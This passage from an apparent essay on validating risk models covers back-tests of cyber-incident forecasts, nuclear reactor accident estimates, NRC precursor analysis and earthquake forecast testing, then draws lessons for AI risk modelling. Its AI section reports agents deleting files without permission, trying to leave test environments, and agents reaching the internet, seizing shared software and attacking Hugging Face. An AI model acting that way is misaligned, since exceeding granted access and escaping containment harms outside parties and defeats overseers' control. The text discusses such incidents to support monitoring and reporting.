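Cyentia's *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* describes a more careful back-test, using forecasts of cyber incidents. The company fitted one model three times, to data ending in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and compared each forecast with the following year. All three outcomes fell within the forecast range, although the model missed a steep rise that began in June 2022. Three successes are limited evidence, because a range that contained the outcome only 70% of the time would still do so three times running in 34% of cases. Cyentia also promised to publish such results regularly, including the bad ones, which prevents the company from showing only its successes.

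A back-test of an AI risk model needs at least six things, all written down before anyone runs it:

1. **A frozen model.** The tester uses a saved version, including its scenarios, numbers and any language models, and changes nothing after seeing a result.
2. **A data cut-off.** Every input has to predate the test period. For a language model, Paleka and colleagues consider the release date a safer limit than the stated end of training, which is sometimes wrong by months. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, also recommends a gap between the training and test periods, and written reasons that cite only evidence from before the forecast.
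3. **An event definition.** Someone who has not seen the model's output applies a written rule to the whole record, so that nobody picks the incidents by hand.
4. **A measure of exposure.** The forecast is a rate per run, conversation, company or year, and the tester can find out how many there were.
5. **A rival baseline.** This could be last year's rate, like the "no change" forecast in OpenAI's study, or a simple trend.
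6. **A scoring rule.** The tester also says in advance which results would count as failure, and calculates whether the test has a reasonable chance of producing them.

Freezing the model conflicts with keeping it up to date. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to revise their estimates whenever important evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI system, but each revision creates a new model with no track record. Modellers can keep scoring the old versions, or they can test the procedure that produces the versions, as Cyentia did by refitting the same model to each period.

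Suppose a frozen model predicts 0.5 break-ins per 100,000 test runs and the baseline predicts two. A year of records then shows three break-ins in 200,000 runs. For that many runs, the model's prediction implies one break-in and the baseline's implies four. The probability of exactly three break-ins is 6% under the model and 20% under the baseline, so the evidence favours the baseline by about 3.2 to 1, but neither prediction fails at the 5% level. If an independent second year produced the same figures, the combined ratio would rise to about 10 to 1, and the model's prediction would fail at that level.

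## How risk models have fared in other fields

Seismologists can score a forecast within a few years because moderate earthquakes are common. Nuclear risk estimates go back to 1975, but engineers still disagree about how accurate those estimates are in light of actual accidents. Cybersecurity companies have begun to publish their own forecasting records. All three fields have had longer than AI research to compare risk models with events.

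### The Reactor Safety Study

American officials had wanted a believable probability for a major reactor accident since the 1950s. In the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated it at between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion per year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that officials recognised these figures were far too optimistic, largely because nobody knew how to estimate the chance that one cause would disable several safety systems at once.

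In 1972 the government began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. A team of more than 50 people examined two reactors using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. In its final report, published in October 1975, the team estimated that accidents were more likely than experts had thought, but that most would do less harm.

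The study implied about 0.005 core damage accidents a year for a fleet of 100 reactors, according to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report. That is one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, or years of operation by a single reactor. Core damage means that the fuel is damaged badly enough that its radioactive material could seriously harm the public if it escaped.

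A review panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method in 1978 but found that the team had understated its uncertainty. The panel also criticised the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, and said the executive summary was overstated. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of cooling water, made worse by human error. The study had found that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought, and that the large pipe breaks that safety planning focused on mattered less. It had therefore identified the right kind of accident, although one accident could not show whether its probability estimate was right.

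The study also correctly warned that a complete loss of electrical power was an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on this until 1988.

### Predicted and observed accidents

After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 and the meltdowns of three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, researchers could compare risk estimates with a longer accident record. Their results depend on which accidents they count. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, counts 11 core meltdowns, a number that Siu and colleagues trace to a list that includes some early, experimental reactors. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted.

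| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, including early experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| World, commercial reactors only | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| United States, water-cooled reactors | 1 | about 3,840 | about 3,840 |

If the 1975 rate had applied to every commercial reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would have been about 0.8. The chance of at least the eight that occurred would have been about one in 700,000. That calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although the same tsunami caused them. Counting them as one accident raises the chance to about one in 7,000, which is still low enough to reject the estimate.

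In the American record, by contrast, Three Mile Island alone is not enough to reject the 1975 estimate, because at that rate the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been 17%. The record does not strongly support the estimate either, since a rate five times as high would fit it better.

Raju tested more recent estimates that manufacturers had published for new designs. The French company Areva claimed about seven core damage accidents per ten million reactor-years for one design, roughly 700 times fewer than the historical average. Raju calculated a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was this low. When he allowed for reactors becoming steadily safer, the probability rose to 3 in 10¹⁶.

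These tiny probabilities are weaker evidence against Areva's figure than they look, partly because Raju assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. If today's rate were as low as Areva's figure, the original rate would have been at most 50 times higher, which implies about half an accident at most over the whole period. Given eight accidents, the assumption nearly rules out Areva's claim. The calculation also concerns the average reactor in the existing world fleet, not a new design that had not yet operated. Raju is right that history gives no support to such a low figure, but it doesn't refute the figure for that design.

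### Can the world's accidents test one plant's estimate?

Siu and colleagues object that pooling figures treats all reactors as interchangeable. In American risk assessments, some boiling-water reactors have a core damage rate about 20 times that of others, depending on details such as the site and the number of backup generators. Operators have also changed their plants after accidents and earlier risk studies.

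Suppose a fleet has 90 reactors that each average one accident per 100,000 years, and ten badly run reactors that each average one per 250 years. The fleet average is then one accident per 2,400 reactor-years, close to the historical record. Someone who rejected the estimate for one of the 90 good reactors in favor of that average would overstate its accident rate by a factor of about 40.

The objection is sound, but it can also be used to dismiss any evidence against an estimate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* notes that people outside the country where an accident happened often respond that "we don't build our reactors that way". If any difference between plants is enough to dismiss an accident, no accident can ever count against the estimate for another plant.

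Adding up the estimates for individual plants avoids both problems, because the plants don't have to be alike. Siu and colleagues do this for the United States and get about 0.005 accidents a year, or a 5% chance of an accident in ten years. An accident in the next decade would count seriously against the estimates as a set, but a decade without one would provide almost no support for them, since it would take about 600 years without an accident to show that the total was too high.

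That total matches the 1975 total, but Siu and colleagues call this largely a coincidence. The 1975 study gave no numerical estimate for core damage from earthquakes or from fires inside the plant, while the newer total includes both. Fukushima, which began with an earthquake and tsunami, belongs to a class of events that the 1975 total left out.

Nuclear engineers have had more success at checking parts of their models. The NRC compared the models' failure rates for individual components, such as pumps, with operating records and found general agreement. Estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with the records for four of the five types studied, and data on the fifth were too limited to judge. Some early estimates of how often accidents would begin relied on expert judgement and turned out to be too high.

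A risk model with accurate data on each component can still get the total risk badly wrong. Raju gives the example of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once, so the failures were not independent.

### How the NRC uses near-accidents

The Lewis panel's review also led the NRC to set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Instead of waiting for meltdowns, the programme estimates how close smaller events came to causing one. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives the most detailed recent figures for the process:

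1. **Collecting reports.** Staff gather reports from plant operators and inspectors. Operators' reports numbered 165 in 2024.
2. **Screening.** Staff set aside events with little bearing on core damage. This removed 141 of the 165 reports and left 24 for analysis.
3. **Calculating the remaining risk.** Analysts match the failures that occurred to accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing had triggered an accident, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that time.
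4. **Applying a threshold.** An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. For events that could start an accident, some plants have a higher threshold.
5. **Following the trend.** Staff track how often precursors occur and how much risk they add up to.

Nine of the 24 events in 2024 passed the threshold for precursors, and an inspection uncovered a tenth precursor that no operator had reported in this way. One reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply in July. Its backup systems worked, and analysts put the chance of core damage at four in a million. The chance was slightly higher for a transformer fire at the Waterford plant, at six in a million, but the fire did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for such events was 18 in a million.

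The programme's first report, covering 1969 to 1979, started from 19,400 event reports. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts selected 529 of these for detailed review and identified 169 as precursors, 52 of which they considered significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a probability of 100%, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant ranked second.

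Analysts can estimate the accident rate by adding up the probabilities that each precursor would have become an accident. If ten events in 200 reactor-years each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.01, or one per 20,000 reactor-years. This method uses far more information than a record of "no accidents in 200 reactor-years". It suits a whole fleet better than a single plant, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) says that the programme's primary aim has always been to measure the risk from all operating plants.

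The number of precursors is a poor measure of risk. American reactors had 74 in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any decade since the programme began, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If those two had gone unreported, the count would have fallen by less than 3%.

The calculation also cannot independently check the risk model, because the probabilities in the third step come from that model. If the model omits a route from a small fault to a meltdown, analysts may dismiss the fault as harmless. The programme does independently test how often the early failures occur. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total in the programme's history. The ten-year trend is not statistically significant, but it gives operators a reason to examine their generators before an accident.

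### Earthquake forecasts that nobody can revise

Seismologists have developed a stricter way to test forecasts. It began in California, where a working group formed in 2001 asked scientists to submit competing models rather than agree on one. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), the scientists had to forecast how many earthquakes would fall in each of many predefined bins of place, time and magnitude. They could use only data from before 2006 to forecast earthquakes from 2006 to 2011.

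This effort grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that runs such tests. When it started an experiment in Italy in August 2009, scientists submitted 18 five-year and ten-year forecasts to a testing centre at ETH Zurich, as *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) describes. The centre, rather than the forecasters, scores the forecasts using only earthquakes recorded after submission, so nobody can adjust a model to fit the test data.

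Most bins contain no earthquakes. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) explains that CSEP therefore relies largely on likelihood tests, which measure the probability a forecast gave to the whole observed pattern of earthquakes and empty bins. Like the logarithmic score, these tests heavily penalise a forecaster who expects no earthquakes anywhere.

CSEP's longest test of daily forecasts ran in California from August 2007 to August 2018. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports that 27 models automatically produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts. Researchers compared the forecasts with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, about one a week. According to the paper, some of the models were consistent with the record.

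In early results from the same project, Bayona's *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* reports that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods, but were consistently good at forecasting where they would happen. The models were therefore better at discriminating between places than they were calibrated on the total number. Bayona suggests regularly updating the part of each model that controls the number of earthquakes, while the location settings seem more stable.

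The Italian results were different, though they concern other models. The *Prospective CSEP Evaluation* of forecasts for Italy (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) found that next-day forecasts matched the number and magnitudes of earthquakes over five years. *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) found that after ten years, none of the forecasts it tested adequately reproduced how earthquakes cluster in space, though models that included known faults came closer. A single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" would have hidden these differences.

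Outsiders can also examine the California forecasts, because *A Benchmark Database of Ten Years of Prospective Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts* (2025) makes them public. Anyone who dislikes CSEP's scoring rule can apply a different one to them.

Frequent moderate earthquakes also provide evidence about rarer, larger ones. As a rule, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. The five-year Italian test included 97 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, of which 14 were at least 4.95, a ratio of about seven. The rule is less certain for the largest earthquakes in a region, so even 597 moderate earthquakes cannot fully validate a forecast of a catastrophic one.

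### Forecasting cyber incidents

Cyentia back-tested a model that forecasts the chance that an organisation will have a security incident within a year. In all three years tested, the outcome fell within the forecast range. The forecast was most accurate for the year from June 2021. It underestimated the following year's increase, and in the year from June 2023 it caught up with the growth but may have missed a slowdown near the end. Cyentia considers these results "fairly decent" for a simple model.

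Cyentia does not report how large its forecast errors were, which a customer would need to know when deciding whether to buy its forecasts. It also gives no comparison with a simple baseline, and a forecast that last year's growth would continue might have done as well. Cyentia chose the model, ran the test and judged the result itself, while CSEP separates the forecaster from the scorer.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System makes a narrower prediction whose results are known much sooner. Every day, it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each publicly known software flaw within the next 30 days. An older scoring system, CVSS, rates how severe a flaw is but not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

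Suppose a forecasting system gives each of 20,000 software flaws a 1% chance of being exploited in the next month. If the flaws are independent, attackers should exploit about 200 of them, give or take roughly 28. If they exploit 400, the forecast is clearly too low, and one month of data is enough to show it. If the scores vary, the same data can also test discrimination, which is whether attackers mostly exploited the flaws with the highest scores.

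If a model predicts that nothing will happen and an attack goes undetected, the prediction will count as correct. Attackers may also use one tool to exploit many flaws at once, which makes the results less independent than the calculation assumes. A successful forecast of exploitation does not validate an estimate of the financial damage, because the test leaves out most of the later steps in an attack.

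### What AI researchers could borrow

AI researchers could copy CSEP's registration rules almost unchanged. Developers and outside modellers could submit forecasts of how often AI agents will delete files without permission or try to leave their test environments, with a separate rate for each level of severity. A testing centre could score every forecast and a "no change" baseline by the same rule. These events happen often enough at large developers to give useful results within months.

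Collecting the outcomes would be much harder than collecting the forecasts. Public instrument networks record earthquakes independently of forecasters, but AI developers own the logs that record misbehaviour. If a centre relied on developers' own counts, its scores would depend on how accurately they reported incidents as well as how accurately they forecast them, so it would need independent audits of the logs.

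A precursor programme would be valuable for AI too, as long as companies had to report near-accidents. Jackson and colleagues say that AI precursors are poorly documented, so mandatory reporting would be useful even before anyone could calculate probabilities from them. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and taken control of shared software before the attack on Hugging Face. Under a programme like the NRC's, an independent analyst would have asked what else had to go wrong before those agents could harm an outside company.

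The analyst could not have answered nearly as precisely as the NRC. If a reactor loses its outside power, engineers can use decades of records to estimate how likely its diesel generators are to start. Nobody has such records for whether an AI agent that gains control of a server will attack a stranger, and a new model may behave differently from earlier ones. Until such records exist, an AI programme could rank events by how many safeguards remained to prevent serious harm, as long as it recognised that one failure might defeat several safeguards.

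Small AI events are also a weaker guide to large ones than moderate earthquakes are to large earthquakes. Nobody has found a stable relationship between the number of deleted files and the number of major attacks. A developer could halve the number of minor accidents by training its agents to be more careful with files, without changing how they would act when given an impossible hacking task.

Exposure is also harder to measure for AI than for nuclear power. Reactor-years are easy to count, but an AI risk modeller would need to know how many runs involved powerful tools, weak supervision and a reason to break the rules. Those conditions can change within weeks, whereas the estimated accident rate for the American reactor fleet took about two decades to halve.

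### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Advocates of quantitative AI risk modelling often cite nuclear power. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, argue that nuclear power and aviation became dramatically safer by making risk management routine, with risk modelling at its centre. They credit modelling with only part of this improvement. That caution is justified, since accidents, new regulations and better equipment changed both industries at the same time.

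SaferAI's team also argues that the Reactor Safety Study was useful even though its numbers were disputed. It forced engineers to write down their assumptions, so critics could attack a specific failure rate instead of a general assurance of safety. Before the Three Mile Island accident, it drew attention to small leaks, and later work allowed regulators to set numerical safety goals. By this argument, AI researchers should publish imperfect models now and improve them, as nuclear engineers did.

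The history of nuclear power gives this argument considerable support. Siu and colleagues describe how risk studies led plants to address weaknesses before any accident had exposed them. They estimate that the total risk for the American fleet is about half what it was in the mid-1990s, although some of the drop reflects better modelling rather than safer plants.

Jackson and colleagues accept the nuclear work as inspiration but think its methods have limited use for the most advanced AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they designed its parts and know the conditions it will operate in. General-purpose AI systems, by contrast, have an open-ended range of uses, their abilities can improve suddenly, and the harm depends on what people do with them. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that developers in effect "grow" an AI system from data and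 computing power and have no complete blueprint of how it works.

The critic who debated SaferAI's cyber models online thought that a model adds a lot in nuclear power, because it combines many known failures in ways an expert could not manage unaided, but that multiplying a few uncertain guesses about criminals adds little.

This objection is strongest against estimates of total risk. Criminals, unlike reactors, look for the weakest safeguard, and a model with fixed success rates does not account for this. The objection is weaker against modelling individual steps, since AI researchers can test some of those with red teams and trials, just as engineers test pumps.

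Gradual improvement of risk models is also less reassuring for AI because the technology changes so quickly. The NRC adopted a policy promoting risk assessment in 1995, 20 years after Rasmussen's report, and nuclear engineers spent much of that time improving models of plants that were still running. If an AI modeller took even two years to correct an estimate, the system it described would probably have almost no users left.

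Even with its longer record, the NRC does not decide a case on a risk model alone. It also considers traditional engineering analysis, expert judgement and inspections. When a plant wants to change its equipment or procedures, the NRC looks at the estimated change in core damage risk as well as the total. Siu and colleagues explain that the change is less sensitive to many of the model's uncertainties because the same model produces both the before and after figures. A law that banned an AI system solely because a model put its risk slightly above a limit would rely on that model more heavily than American nuclear regulators rely on theirs.
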